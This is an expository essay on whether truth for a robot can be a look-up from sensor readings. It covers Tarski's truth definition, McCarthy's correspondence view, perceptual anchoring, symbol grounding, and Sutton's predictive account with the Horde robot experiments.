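# Truth as a look-up between a formal system and sensor outputs

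## Truth in a formal system, and what a sensor adds

A theory of truth explains what makes a sentence, a belief or some other representation true. One proposal concerns a machine that stores sentences about its surroundings and has sensors to observe them. It holds that a sentence in the machine is true when a fixed procedure, given the sensor readings, returns "yes" for it, which would make truth a kind of look-up. Mathematical logic supplies much of what this proposal needs, because logicians have had an exact definition of truth for formal languages since the 1930s, but how to get from a sensor to a symbol is much less settled.

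A kitchen robot has a camera above the table and a weight pad on part of the tabletop. It stores the sentence "the cup is on the table", which is On(cup, table) in logical notation. "Cup" and "table" are names, each standing for one object. On is a predicate, a symbol for a relation between two objects; other predicates, such as Dish in Dish(cup), take a single object. A formal system is a language like this one, with exact rules for forming sentences and for deriving some sentences from others.

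The rules concern only the shapes of the symbols. From On(cup, table) and "if On(cup, table), then not On(cup, floor)", the robot can derive "not On(cup, floor)" by the rule called modus ponens. The derivation would still work if an engineer replaced On, cup, table and floor with four meaningless strings. The symbols refer to things only under an interpretation, which assigns an object to each name, a set of objects to each one-place predicate like Dish, and a set of ordered pairs of objects to On. Logicians call a set of objects together with such an interpretation a model.

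### Tarski's definition on three objects

The Polish logician Alfred Tarski published his definition of truth in 1933. He began with a condition that any such definition ought to meet, which he explained in *Truth and Proof*, a 1969 article for *Scientific American*, with a famous example: "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The left side names a sentence, and the right side uses that sentence to describe snow. In the robot's case, "On(cup, table)" is true if and only if the cup is on the table. Philosophers call these equivalences T-sentences, and Tarski counted a definition of truth for a language as adequate if it implies the T-sentence of every sentence in that language.

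Truth is easy to define for a small enough language. Tarski imagines a fragment of English with exactly 1,000 sentences. Joining the T-sentences for all of them with "and", then tidying up the form, gives a definition of truth for the fragment. But most formal languages have infinitely many sentences, because "and" can always join two into a longer one. Tarski therefore defined truth for the simplest sentences first, then for the longer sentences built from them.

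A model with three objects is enough to see how. Let it contain a cup, a table and a plate, with a name for each. Dish applies to the cup and the plate. The entries for On are these:

| | on the cup | on the table | on the plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cup is | no | yes | no |
| the table is | no | no | no |
| the plate is | no | yes | no |

An atomic sentence consists of a predicate and its names, with no "not", "and" or "every". It is true when the predicate's table has a "yes" for the objects the names stand for, taken in order. On(cup, table) is true because the cup's row has a "yes" in the column for the table. On(table, cup) is false. "Not F" is true exactly when F is not true. "F and G" is true exactly when both F and G are true. So "On(cup, table) and not On(cup, plate)" is true because the cup's row has a "yes" in the column for the table and a "no" in the column for the plate.

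Sentences with "every" require an extra step. The sentence "for every x, On(x, table)" contains On(x, table), which is neither true nor false because x does not name anything. Tarski therefore first defined a different notion, satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* sets out clause by clause. An assignment gives each variable an object, and it satisfies On(x, y) when the pair of objects it gives to x and y is in the table for On. The clauses for "not" and "and" carry over. An assignment satisfies "for every x, G" when G is satisfied whichever object in the model one gives to x, keeping the other variables unchanged. A sentence with no free variables is true when every assignment satisfies it.

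With three objects, anyone can check this by hand. "For every x, On(x, table)" is false because it holds for the cup and the plate but not for the table, which is not on itself. "Every dish is on the table" is true. Its formal version is "for every x, not (Dish(x) and not On(x, table))". The cup and the plate are dishes, but both are on the table, and the table is not a dish, so no object makes the part in brackets true.

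Nearly all the languages Tarski studied in 1933 had fixed meanings. In 1956 he and his colleague Robert Vaught published the version that lets symbols like On take their meaning from whichever model is in use, which suits a robot. On(cup, table) can be true at eight o'clock and false at nine, after somebody has carried the cup to the sink. The model's table for On has changed, but the sentence and the clauses are the same.

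Suppose the robot's language had names for its own sentences and a predicate True that obeyed all the T-sentences. The robot could then form the sentence "This sentence is not true," whose T-sentence would yield a contradiction, known as the liar paradox. Tarski's remedy was to define truth in a second, richer language, the metalanguage, and to keep the word "true" out of the first. This restriction matters little for a kitchen robot, because its sentences are about cups and plates, and its engineers can use English to discuss whether they are true.

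### A table that somebody filled in

Tarski's definition is already a look-up, at least on a finite model. A short program could store the nine entries for On and the three for Dish, and return "true" or "false" for any sentence in the language. But a person typed those entries, and if they had put "no" in the cup's row under the table's column, the program would have returned "false" for On(cup, table) without malfunctioning.

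Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, made a similar philosophical complaint. He argued that Tarski had explained the truth of whole sentences in terms of what their names denote and what their predicates apply to. That is a real achievement, and it is exactly what one wants for mathematical logic, but it leaves open why a given name denotes a given thing. Tarski's official definitions seem to avoid the question because they leave no words like "denotes" undefined. They do this by translating each name separately. For a simplified German, one line of the definition would pair "Deutschland" with Germany.

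Field replied that a correct list is not yet an explanation. He used the example of valence, the number that represents how a chemical element combines with others. A chemist in the late nineteenth century could have "defined" valence by writing each element next to its number. Even if every entry were correct, the list would not have explained what about an element's atoms gives it its valence, which scientists worked out only early in the twentieth century. Field wanted a similar explanation for words, a physical account of the connection between a name and the thing it names.

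Nothing here shows that Tarski's clauses are wrong, and Field did not think they were, but they don't explain what connects a word to the thing it refers to. Like the list of valences, the typed table in the robot's memory leaves that connection unexplained. A sensor looks like a good candidate for supplying it, because a camera and a weight pad are physically connected to the kitchen. The table's entries could come from the cup's effects on the sensors instead of from a typist.

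Tarski came close to this idea in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (1944). He imagined languages with an exact structure in which the right to assert a sentence depends partly on "other, non-linguistic factors", and he thought it would be important to construct one rich enough for a branch of empirical science. But his remark concerns when one may assert a sentence, which he kept separate from what makes the sentence true.

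The robot needs a grounding relation, a rule or learned function that determines which readings count for which symbols, to turn readings into entries. Suppose the cup weighs 300 grams. An engineer might write a rule that puts "yes" in the entry for On(cup, table) when the pad shows between 250 and 600 grams (the cup may have tea in it) and an image-recognition program scores "cup" at 0.9 or higher for the current camera frame. At eight o'clock the pad shows 310 grams and the program gives 0.96, so the entry becomes "yes". Tarski's clauses then determine the truth of sentences containing "and", "not" and "every" from the entries, so those words need no sensors of their own.

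"Every" does depend on the sensors, though less obviously. The typed model came with its three objects, but the robot has to get its list of objects from its sensors. If the camera misses a saucer on the draining board, "every dish is on the table" can be true in the robot's model while it is false in the kitchen.

Three things need to be distinguished: the sentence, which is a string of symbols in memory; the sensor reading, such as 310 grams at eight o'clock; and the state of the world that caused the reading, here the cup's location. They usually agree, which is why people install sensors, but they can differ. A jar of sugar with a cup printed on its side could produce the same 310 grams and a high score from the camera, and the robot would enter "yes" with no cup on the table. If a cup is at the far edge of the table, beyond the pad, the pad reads zero and the robot enters "no" even though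 the cup is on the table. Both answers are wrong because the right-hand side of the robot's T-sentence mentions a cup and a table, not a pad.

### Definition and test

A definition of truth states what being true consists in. A test of truth is a procedure for finding out whether something is true, and it can fail even when the definition is right. Tarski said bluntly that he had provided a definition, not a test. For example, someone who consults his definition to learn whether the three bisectors of a triangle meet in one point will learn only that the theorem is true if they always do. Finding out whether they do requires geometry. Tarski thought people should keep looking for at least partial tests, and he regarded mathematical proof as one of them.

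Operationalist philosophers of science reject any definition that does not come with a test. Tarski answered that a consistent operationalist would have to give up "atom" and "gene" as well, since their definitions include no method for deciding whether a particular thing is an atom or a gene. This seems right as a defence of science in general. It is less conclusive against an engineer with one kitchen and a dozen predicates, who might hope to define each predicate by a rule about sensor readings alone.

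Most classical theories of truth try to define it. On the correspondence view, a representation is true when the world is as it represents it to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* traces the idea to Aristotle and gives Bertrand Russell's 1912 formula, that a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact and false when there is none. The computer scientist John McCarthy later recommended the view to robot designers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth*, Tarski is usually read as a correspondence theorist too. He found the traditional slogans vague and cited a survey in which only 15% of respondents agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality" to them, while 90% agreed that "it is snowing" is true if and only if it is snowing.

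The coherence view makes truth a matter of representations fitting together in a single system. Its classical statement is H. H. Joachim's book of 1906, in which truth belongs fully only to the whole system and single judgments have a share in it. (One can also take coherence merely as evidence, as when the camera and the pad agree.)

Pragmatists define truth by what a belief does for the person who holds it, and William James is the usual example. Russell's hostile summary was that truth is whatever is useful to believe. Wilson, in *Pragmatism and Truth*, considers James the classical pragmatist most open to that charge, but finds hints in his writings more than a precise theory.

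On the deflationary view, there is very little to define about truth. "It is true that the cup is on the table" amounts to "the cup is on the table", so we can drop the extra words. Tarski discussed an early form of this view, which he associated with the Polish philosopher Tadeusz Kotarbiński, and objected that the words are not always so easy to drop. For example, an engineer who doesn't know what the robot stored on Tuesday can still claim that everything it stored was true, but has no obvious way to say this without the word "true".

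The sensor look-up could be a definition of truth or a test for it. If it is a test, it gave a wrong answer in the case of the sugar jar. The engineer can count such errors and narrow the range of weights, but only if she has another way to find out whether the cup was there. Russell made this point in *Philosophical Essays* against pragmatists who offered usefulness as only a sign of truth. He argued that to show the sign is reliable, one must already know, in many cases, which beliefs are true.

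If the look-up defines truth, it cannot return a wrong answer about On(cup, table), because being true means getting a "yes". "On(cup, table)" is then true if and only if the readings pass the rule. But it is also true if and only if the cup is on the table, by the T-sentence. Together, these imply that the cup is on the table if and only if the readings pass, and the jar is a counterexample. Russell raised a similar objection to the pragmatist definition, under which the belief that something exists can be "true" even though the thing does not exist.

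Someone who wants to keep the definition can reject the T-sentence. Tarski thought any rival to his conception would require rejecting at least some T-sentences. Alternatively, they can say that On(cup, table) was only ever about readings, perhaps including all those that better sensors would give as well as those of one camera and one pad. This second reply has some merit, because the robot has access to the cup only through its sensors, and a definition in terms of a state of the world that it can never inspect separately might seem to be of no use to it. The engineer, who can walk into the kitchen and pick up the jar, will probably disagree. This leaves open whether the truth of On(cup, table) consists in the look-up, or whether the look-up is only a fallible way of finding it out.

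## Correspondence as a design rule for robots

People who build robots have a practical reason to treat the look-up as fallible. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, began to explain why in an unfinished memo, *The correspondence theory is right for robots* (1983). He imagined a household robot with television cameras for eyes that would cook, pay the bills and buy supplies when they ran low. Its program would store sentences in a logical language. The programmer would type some of them, and the program would produce others from camera images. Under the heading "Truth", McCarthy started a list of tasks and the information each would require, but he never filled in the first item.

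McCarthy (2006), in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, contrasted philosophers, who ask what knowledge is, with designers, who ask what knowledge a machine needs and how to build it in. A designer can print out the sentences in a robot's memory and check them against the kitchen itself. If the memory contains On(cup, table) and the only thing on the table is a jar of sugar, the robot has a false belief, and she can look for the cause. Perhaps the range of weights is too wide, or the image-recognition program gives high scores to pictures of cups. For McCarthy, debugging a robot includes detecting false beliefs and changing how the robot gets its information so that its beliefs correspond better to the facts. His own example was a robot policeman that believes a car is going 20 miles an hour when it is going 75.

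This is a good reason to keep "the rule returned yes" apart from "the cup is on the table", but it is a weaker argument for correspondence over other theories of truth. Someone who thinks truth is whatever careful observers would agree on can debug the robot the same way, by comparing its sentences with what she and her colleagues see in the kitchen.

McCarthy answered that view in a companion memo, *Jurgen Habermas "Theories of Truth", Wahrheitstheorien* (1983). The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had proposed that a statement is true if rational discussion could bring everyone to agree with it. McCarthy objected that everyone who ever lived could be wrong about something, and that a sentence can be true even if nobody ever thinks of it. He used the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. If intelligent creatures evolved inside such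 a grid, their physicists might guess that their world was a grid. Their philosophers might object that the guess was only part of a coherent set of sentences, but anyone looking at the grid from outside could see that the physicists were right. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had accused realists of claiming a "God's eye view" of the world, and McCarthy accepted the phrase as a good description of his position.

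The example shows that truth and agreement can differ in a small world that someone outside it can inspect. It's less clear what the example shows about our own world, which nobody can inspect from outside. The kitchen robot is an easier case because its engineer can inspect its world from outside.

### Reference and appearance

McCarthy also wanted a correspondence theory of reference, the relation between a name and the thing it names. His simplest test is to tell a robot to pick up block B3 and see whether it picks up that block. He expected this theory to be more elaborate than the theory of truth, because a sentence can only be true or false, while a name could refer to any of many objects.

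A robot needs both theories. Suppose two identical cups, cup-22 and cup-23, are on the table, but the robot has mixed them up. On(cup-22, table) and On(cup-23, table) are both true, so comparing them with the table doesn't reveal the mistake. It shows up when somebody asks for cup-22 and gets the other cup. The B3 test would catch this, but it doesn't answer Field's question about what makes a name refer to one thing and not another. McCarthy complained that hardly anyone had studied reference to things in the real world.

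Correspondence also requires distinguishing reality from appearance, which McCarthy defined as the information coming through the robot's sensors. A chess program that receives typed moves can ignore the difference, but a robot that plays on a wooden board needs a vision program to work out the opponent's move from a camera image of the pieces. McCarthy wanted the robot itself to represent the difference, so that it would not always believe what it saw. Suppose a man sees a dog, or perhaps only a hologram of one. McCarthy thought AI needs the relations between the man and the dog, between the man and the dog's appearance, and between dogs and their appearances, but need not treat any of them as the most basic.

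According to McCarthy, designers hardly ever define a robot's concepts in terms of experiments. They write axioms that describe part of how a concept behaves, for instance that a cup on the table is not on the floor, and only some of these axioms connect the concept to observations. The rule about weights between 250 and 600 grams would be one that does, rather than a definition of On(cup, table). An engineer can replace the pad and rewrite the rule without changing what On means.

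McCarthy thought the robot needs the word "true" as well. His reason in *excess material from a letter to Putnam* (1983) is close to Tarski's reason for keeping the word. The robot needs it to state general rules about its sources, such as "whatever John says is true". If John says snow is white, the robot can infer that "snow is white" is true, and from this that snow is white. Tarski's liar paradox does not arise if the rule covers only sentences that don't contain the word "true". An engineer could write a similar rule for the robot's sensors, but the sugar jar would be a counterexample.

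### Attaching symbols to procedures

McCarthy's two theories give a designer a goal but no method for connecting a symbol to anything. Richard Weyhrauch, also at Stanford, built an early version of this connection into a reasoning program called FOL. In *Prolegomena to a Theory of Formal Reasoning* (1978), he supplemented the program's axioms with a simulation structure, which he explained as the part of a model that a computer can calculate. A fuller journal version followed in 1980.

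In semantic attachment, the user links a symbol to a procedure or a piece of data in the programming language LISP. If the user attaches "+" to LISP's procedure for adding, the program FOL can decide whether 2 + 3 = 5 by running the procedure and comparing the result with 5, instead of deriving the equation from the axioms of arithmetic. Where a symbol has no attachment, FOL has to rely on derivation.

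Semantic attachment works very well for arithmetic, because a computer can add numbers without information about the outside world. In the kitchen, the engineer could attach On to a procedure that reads the pad and the camera and returns "true" or "false". But "cup" would then be attached to a piece of data rather than to an actual cup. Weyhrauch hoped FOL would help explain how we form theories about the outside world from sense impressions, but semantic attachment alone does not explain this.

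### Anchoring a name to a cup

In *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000) addressed the part of the problem that concerns particular physical objects. They defined anchoring as linking the symbol for an object to the sensor data that come from that object, and keeping the link up to date. Every robot that uses symbols has to do this somehow, but they found no systematic study of it. They illustrated their definition with an unmanned aircraft that watched traffic and a mobile robot that navigated an office.

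Coradeschi and Loutfi describe the framework's three main parts in detail in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*. The symbol system contains names such as cup-22, predicates such as "red", and a method of inference. The perceptual system produces percepts, which are collections of measurements that the system assumes come from a single object. An attribute is one measurable property, such as hue or width. The predicate grounding relation connects the two systems with a set of triples, each containing a predicate, an attribute and a value. If (red, hue, 8) is in the set, then a hue of 8 counts as red.

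Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, which runs from 0 to 360 degrees and has pure red at 0. An engineer might let "red" cover the hues from 345 to 360 and from 0 to 15, and let "small" cover widths up to 12 centimetres. Suppose somebody asks for the small red cup, and the camera sees three cups:

| Percept | Hue | Width | Red? | Small? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 cm | yes | yes |
| B | 24 | 9 cm | no | yes |
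| C | 352 | 14 cm | yes | no |

Only A matches. In the evening, a yellowish lamp shifts A's hue to 19, and now nothing matches, although nobody has touched the cup.

Andersson, Coradeschi and Saffiotti (1999) used fuzzy sets, in which membership is a matter of degree, to handle uncertain vision data. Their system reasoned about cars seen from an unmanned helicopter. In the kitchen, the engineer could give hues from 0 to 15 full membership in "red" and let the degree fall evenly to zero at 35. Cup A, whose hue is 19 under the lamp, would then be red to degree (35 − 19)/20 = 0.8. If the lamp also shifts B's hue by 11 degrees, B ends up at 35 and gets zero, so the robot still picks A. This is better than a hard limit, but 0.8 only measures how well the hue fits the word, not the probability that the robot has found the right cup.

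Bonarini, Matteucci and Restelli proposed an alternative model that combines uncertain percepts from several sensors and different agents. A single percept can also be incomplete. The version of the framework that Coradeschi and Loutfi describe allows a partial match when the robot has not yet observed some properties, as long as all the observed ones fit.

The grounding relation also covers only predicates that apply to a single object, like "red", whereas On relates two objects. The engineer could turn "on the table" into a property of the cup alone by listing the positions that lie on the tabletop, but the list would be wrong once somebody moved the table.

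When the robot finds a match, it creates an anchor, a record that holds the symbol, the latest percept and the best estimates of the object's properties. Coradeschi and Saffiotti's original framework has three operations for this purpose:

- Find takes a symbol with a description, such as "cup-22, small and red", and looks for a percept that fits.
- Track updates the anchor as new images arrive. If somebody slides the cup three centimetres, the name stays with it and only the stored position changes.
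- Reacquire restores the link when the cup comes back into view, for instance after someone has stood in front of the camera.

(In the later version, tracking preserves the anchor while the object is out of view, and an operation called acquire creates anchors for objects that nobody has asked about.)

The robot can easily get reference wrong when it reacquires an object. Suppose a visitor swaps cup-22 for an identical cup while blocking the camera's view. The new cup matches everything in the anchor, so the robot gives it the old name and would fail McCarthy's test if somebody asked for cup-22.

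Coradeschi and Loutfi also describe a trial in which a robot with a camera and an electronic nose patrolled a corridor containing garbage cans. It created an anchor for each can it saw, then drove up to the cans to record their smells. The smells stayed in the anchors while the visual data changed. Later, someone took a can away. The robot kept the anchor for a while, because a missing percept could be a glitch. It lowered a number called the anchor's "life" while it did not see the can where it expected to, and it deleted the anchor when no life remained.

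Until then, the robot still had a record of the can, even though the sentence "the can is in the corridor" had become false when somebody removed the can. If the designer made anchors expire sooner, the robot would also lose track of cans that were merely out of sight.

### What a sensor axiom lets a robot conclude

A robot that plans its actions also has to reason about what its sensor readings mean. In action logics, which are formal languages for describing actions and their effects, sensor axioms define these meanings. *ALPprolog* (Drescher and Thielscher, 2011) gives the example of an agent that looks for gold in a maze where one cell contains a deadly threat. According to the sensor axiom, the agent's smell sensor returns "true" if and only if at least one cell next to the agent contains the threat, and "false" otherwise.

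The meaning of a reading therefore depends on where the agent is. If the cells form a row and the agent detects a smell in cell 2, the threat is in cell 1 or cell 3. If the agent has just come from cell 1 and knows it was safe, the threat must be in cell 3.

ALPprolog, the programming language that Drescher and Thielscher developed, stores such knowledge as a list and checks many sentences by looking them up in it. This look-up differs from the one in Tarski's model, where "F or G" is true only if F is true or G is true. The robot's list can contain "the gold is in cell 4 or cell 5" without containing either half, so the program can confirm that sentence but cannot determine which cell holds the gold. The list describes what the robot knows, which may be less than what is true.

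Drescher and Thielscher also point out a logical problem with adding sensor results to the axioms. A method of inference is sound if it derives only what follows from the axioms. The axioms about the maze imply that the smell sensor will return "true" or "false", but not which. If the agent perceives a smell and adds this result to its axioms, it may derive conclusions that did not follow from the original ones. They address this by listing all the sensor results from a run as extra assumptions, so that whatever the program derives follows from the original axioms, the program and these results together.

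This problem would arise even with perfect sensors, but the remedy also helps to locate the error when sensor readings lead the robot to a false conclusion. Each conclusion is conditional on the readings and on the axioms that interpret them. Suppose the kitchen robot has an axiom stating that the rule for the pad and the camera returns "yes" if and only if there is a cup on the pad. When the sugar jar makes the rule return "yes", the robot validly derives On(cup, table). The pad's reading of 310 grams is accurate, but the axiom that links the readings to a cup is false, so listing the readings as assumptions does not make the conclusion true.

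### The symbol grounding problem

In all these systems, a person decided how the symbols relate to the readings. The psychologist Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that a formal system whose symbols mean something only to the people who interpret it has no meanings of its own. He compared it to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, who goes from one string of unfamiliar characters to the next without finding out what any of them means. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols can get their meaning from something other than more symbols or an outside interpreter. Harnad suggested starting with names for categories that a system has learned to recognise from sensor inputs. The system could then use these names to learn others. For example, if it can recognise horses and stripes, it can learn the name "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

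Anchoring addresses a smaller problem than symbol grounding. It links the name cup-22 to one physical object and assumes that the range of hues that count as red is already settled. McCarthy wrote that he wasn't sure what people meant by the symbol grounding problem. His doubt makes some sense from a designer's point of view, because a robot that fetches the right cup is useful no matter who chose the range of hues. But who chose it matters more if the robot has to learn new words without the designer's help.

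Luc Steels, a Belgian AI researcher, announced in 2008 that the symbol grounding problem had a solution. His evidence came from language games between artificial agents, some of them robots. In a typical game, two agents look at the same scene. The speaker picks an object and looks for a category that sets it apart from the others, such as a range of hues. It then says a word for that category, inventing one if necessary. The hearer points to the object it takes the word to mean. If this is the right object, both agents strengthen their link between the word and the category. Otherwise they weaken it, and the speaker shows the hearer which object it meant. After many games, the agents share a vocabulary that no human wrote for them. *Anchoring of semiotic symbols* (Vogt, 2003) uses a robot experiment with such games to show how anchoring can work from the bottom up. Each symbol in the paper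 combines a form, a meaning and a referent.

Critics reply that the experimenters still chose the sensors, wrote the rules of the game and decided what would count as success. Some philosophers therefore demand that a solution start without any built-in meanings and take none from outside, and by this standard the problem remains open. The standard may be too strict, since human infants also start with something built in. McCarthy cited evidence that babies have innate knowledge that objects persist when out of sight, and he recommended building as much knowledge as possible into robots.

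The games show that a grounding relation can come from interaction with objects instead of a hand-written list. But agents can succeed in a game while sharing a mistake. If both take the sugar jar for a cup, they will use the same word for it and point to the same object.

Today, designers often get the grounding relation by training a neural network, and the kitchen robot's image-recognition program could work this way. Developers show the network many labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers until it gives high scores for "cup" to pictures with that label and low scores to the rest. Other models learn from pictures with captions. They convert a picture and a phrase into two lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are, so an engineer can search for "a red cup with a chipped handle" without first collecting examples of one. The grounding relation is then a function from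 pixels to scores, and nobody can read it as a list of triples. The engineer still has to choose a cut-off score, such as 0.9.

Networks like this recognise cups far more reliably than a handwritten rule about hue and width, and their categories resemble the learned ones Harnad had in mind. But the labels or captions usually came from people, who had often seen only a photograph. If the photograph shows just the printed side of the sugar jar, somebody may well label it "cup", and the network will learn that mistake.

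### A robot without its designer

McCarthy's argument relies on somebody who can look at both the robot's sentences and the kitchen, and who may not always be there. McCarthy recognised a related limit in programs for which a person decides in advance what to take into account, such as those for the blocks world, a simple setting often used in AI experiments. On(x, y) works well there because each block is either on another or not, and the basic language cannot express that a block is partly on another. If this becomes inadequate, people redesign the system from outside. Nobody can redesign a human being this way, so humans have to cope with new phenomena unaided, and McCarthy thought a human-level AI system would need the same ability.

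Suppose the robot is alone with the sugar jar. It can inspect the sentence On(cup, table) in its memory, but it learns about the table only through its sensors. It can take more readings by turning the jar around. If the camera then shows a label and no handle, the robot could correct the entry and perhaps tighten its rule, much as the engineer would have done. To do this, it would compare some readings with others and rely on other sentences about what cups look like. If the jar passed every test the robot could carry out, the robot would have no reason to change anything, while the engineer might open the lid and taste the sugar.

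The engineer also relies on her senses, so her advantage is partly a matter of degree. Her eyes and hands work independently of the robot's camera and pad, and she is much better at telling jars from cups. This is enough for McCarthy's purpose, because a designer can improve a robot without being infallible. On its own, the robot has to notice its errors in some other way, for example by turning a "cup" around and not finding the handle it expected.

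## Truth as the successful prediction of sensor readings

A robot that turns a "cup" around to look for the handle is testing a prediction. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a numerical reward), thought a machine should check everything it knows in roughly this way. *Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001) states the verification principle: an AI system can gain knowledge and keep it correct only as far as it can check that knowledge itself. McCarthy's designer compares the robot's sentences with the kitchen, but Sutton wanted the robot to do its own checking, because a system that relies on people to find its errors can't grow beyond what people can monitor.

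Sutton took his main example from chess. Programmers wrote rules into many early chess programs about which moves suit which positions, and the more rules they added, the more the rules interfered with each other. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, searched ahead instead, so it could confirm for itself that a move led to a good position. But people had tuned the formula that scored the positions at the end of its search, and it could not check that formula. The backgammon program TD-Gammon did better by his standard because it improved its own scoring.

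In a note from the day before, Sutton (2001) used an example very close to the kitchen robot's sentence. Anyone can state that a book is on the table, he wrote, but spelling out how to check this is very complicated, even if one covers only a little of it, such as the sights and sensations of picking the book up. Similarly, On(cup, table) takes up only a few bytes, but to check it the robot might have to grip the cup's handle, lift the cup, and see whether the pad's reading falls by 300 grams.

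Sutton also distinguished grounding knowledge from verifying it. A robot that recognises doorways in camera images has grounded knowledge. But if it labels something a doorway and then can't get through, it needs a way to detect the failure and correct its recogniser, and he thought most robots of the time had none. For chairs, he proposed a routine for sitting down. A robot that can measure whether it has managed to sit can improve its own recogniser of "sittable things" without asking anyone which things are chairs. The kitchen robot could likewise learn to tell the sugar jar from a cup by trying to lift each by the handle.

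"Sittable thing" isn't quite the same as "chair", because a sturdy crate would also pass the test. Sutton accepted that such a machine's categories might differ from people's, but this is awkward for an engineer who wants the robot to fetch what she calls a cup.

### A prediction with a correct value

A robot can only verify a prediction that is definite enough to fail. Sutton and his colleagues express predictions as general value functions. Each has a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions; a signal, which is any number the robot receives or computes; and a discount, a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later values of the signal. The general value function is the expected discounted sum of the signal if the robot follows the policy. With a constant discount γ, the formula in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) becomes:

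v(t) = E[C(t+1) + γ·C(t+2) + γ²·C(t+3) + …]

C(t+1) is the value of the signal one step from now, and E stands for the average over the ways things might go.

Suppose the kitchen robot has a gripper with a contact sensor. The policy is "keep moving the gripper towards the cup", the signal is 1 on the step when the gripper first touches something and 0 on all other steps, and the discount is 0.9. If the gripper will first make contact on the third step, the correct value at the start is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, so a robot that predicts 0.5 is wrong by 0.31. The correct value rises to 0.9 one step later and to 1 just before contact.

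The number combines how soon contact will come with how likely it is. An 81% chance of contact on the next step, and none after that, also gives 0.81. A second prediction with a different discount separates the two cases. With a discount of 0.5, certain contact on the third step gives 0.25, while the 81% chance on the next step still gives 0.81.

The robot can learn these values without labels from a person, by a method called temporal-difference learning. After each step, it takes the signal it has just received, adds 0.9 times its estimate for the new situation, and moves its previous estimate towards the result. Suppose all its estimates start at 0 and it corrects each one fully. On the first approach to the cup, only the estimate for the last position before contact changes, and it becomes 1. On the second approach, the estimate for the position before that becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the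 third, the starting position gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. (In practice, the robot would correct its estimates by a fraction of the error each time, because real outcomes vary.)

In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) turned this into an account of truth. A piece of knowledge in this form is true, "or more precisely, accurate", to the extent that its numbers match those of the value function it approximates. This is stricter than the look-up in one respect, because present readings can't show whether a prediction is true. The sugar jar passes the rule about weight and image score at eight o'clock, but a prediction that the gripper will close on a handle can still fail a few seconds later.

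Here too, the definition of a correct prediction differs from the test for one. The correct value is an average over possible futures, but the robot experiences only one future at a time. Sutton and colleagues treated the true value function as the ground truth, while acknowledging that a prediction's error can rarely be measured exactly. They also defined that function over the states of the world, which the agent senses "perhaps incompletely". Whether 0.81 is correct therefore depends on what the world would do if the robot kept reaching, even if the robot never reaches. This is closer to correspondence than one might expect, because the prediction has to match something outside the robot's memory, although it describes a series of readings and not a cup.

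### The Horde experiments

Horde is a learning system made up of many small learners, called demons, that each learn one general value function. Sutton and colleagues tested it on the Critterbot, a comma-shaped, three-wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields, nearby objects and the state of its own motors. They considered it difficult, and perhaps futile, to model by hand how the surroundings affect these readings. The magnetic sensor, for instance, could respond to computer servers in the next room.

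In the first experiment, a demon learned to predict how many time steps, each about 30 milliseconds long, remained before the robot reached an obstacle. The robot drove towards a wall repeatedly at a constant speed, and the predicted times came to match the actual ones closely. The count stopped when the reading from the front infrared sensor passed a fixed threshold, and this reading alone defined an obstacle. A dark object that reflected little infrared light could therefore come very close to the robot without counting as one.

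Another demon learned how long the robot would take to stop spinning. Sutton and colleagues let the demon learn with the robot on carpet, then held the robot in the air, and finally put it on a wooden floor. Each change made the demon's predictions wrong, and the demon adjusted them until they were accurate again. It divided the wheel's speed into eight ranges and learned a stopping time for the relevant range. Because it had no representation of carpet or wood, it could only revise that time after the floor had changed. A robot that stored the sentence "the floor is wood" could in principle have switched to the right stopping time immediately.

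The demons can also learn off-policy, meaning that they learn about one way of behaving while the robot behaves in another. In one experiment, the robot spun left, spun right or stopped at random for 100,000 steps while eight demons each learned to maximise one sensor reading, such as the wheel's speed or the output of an infrared sensor on the tail. When the researchers let each demon control the robot in turn, all eight did almost as well as possible. In another experiment, the robot wandered at random for about eight and a half hours in a pen with a bright lamp on one side. A demon trained on the recorded data could then usually turn the robot around and drive it straight to the lamp.

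Off-policy learning matters for verification because the robot can't try everything. If it has often started reaching for the cup and then quickly done something else, it can use those brief attempts to learn something about what would happen if it kept reaching.

Sutton and colleagues suggested that demons could also use each other's answers. One could learn the probability of a bump within a few seconds of random movement, which is a rough version of "near an obstacle". Another could then predict whether the robot would be near an obstacle after following a wall to its end. They didn't test this, and they called it an important limitation that they had only hinted at how a robot would use such knowledge.

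### Accurate predictions that are no use

Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, asked what happens when a robot uses its predictions. They imagined a signal that jumps from 0 to 1, stays there briefly and drops back, and compared two ways of estimating its value. One estimate rises before the signal does. The other repeats the signal's previous value, so it rises too late. In their example, the late estimate had the smaller total error. If the signal represents a collision, that estimate rises only after the collision has happened.

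An example with the gripper shows how this is possible. Suppose the robot makes one contact in 1,000 steps, with a discount of 0.9. A demon that always predicts 0 is wrong by 1 just before the contact, by 0.9 one step earlier, by 0.81 before that, and so on, so its squared errors add up to about 5.3. A second demon is exactly right for the last 20 steps before contact but 0.1 too high for the other 980, so its squared errors add up to 9.8. The first demon has the better score, but the robot can use only the second demon's predictions to decide when to slow down its arm.

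Kearney and colleagues then built an example in the video game Minecraft. An agent moved around a square room and received 100 randomly chosen pixels of its view, plus a signal indicating whether it was touching a wall. One learner used these inputs to predict whether the agent would touch something if it reached forward. A second learner tried to predict the same thing from a single constant input, so its prediction could do little more than drift towards 1 while the agent touched a wall and drift back afterwards. The second learner scored better on a standard measure of learning progress.

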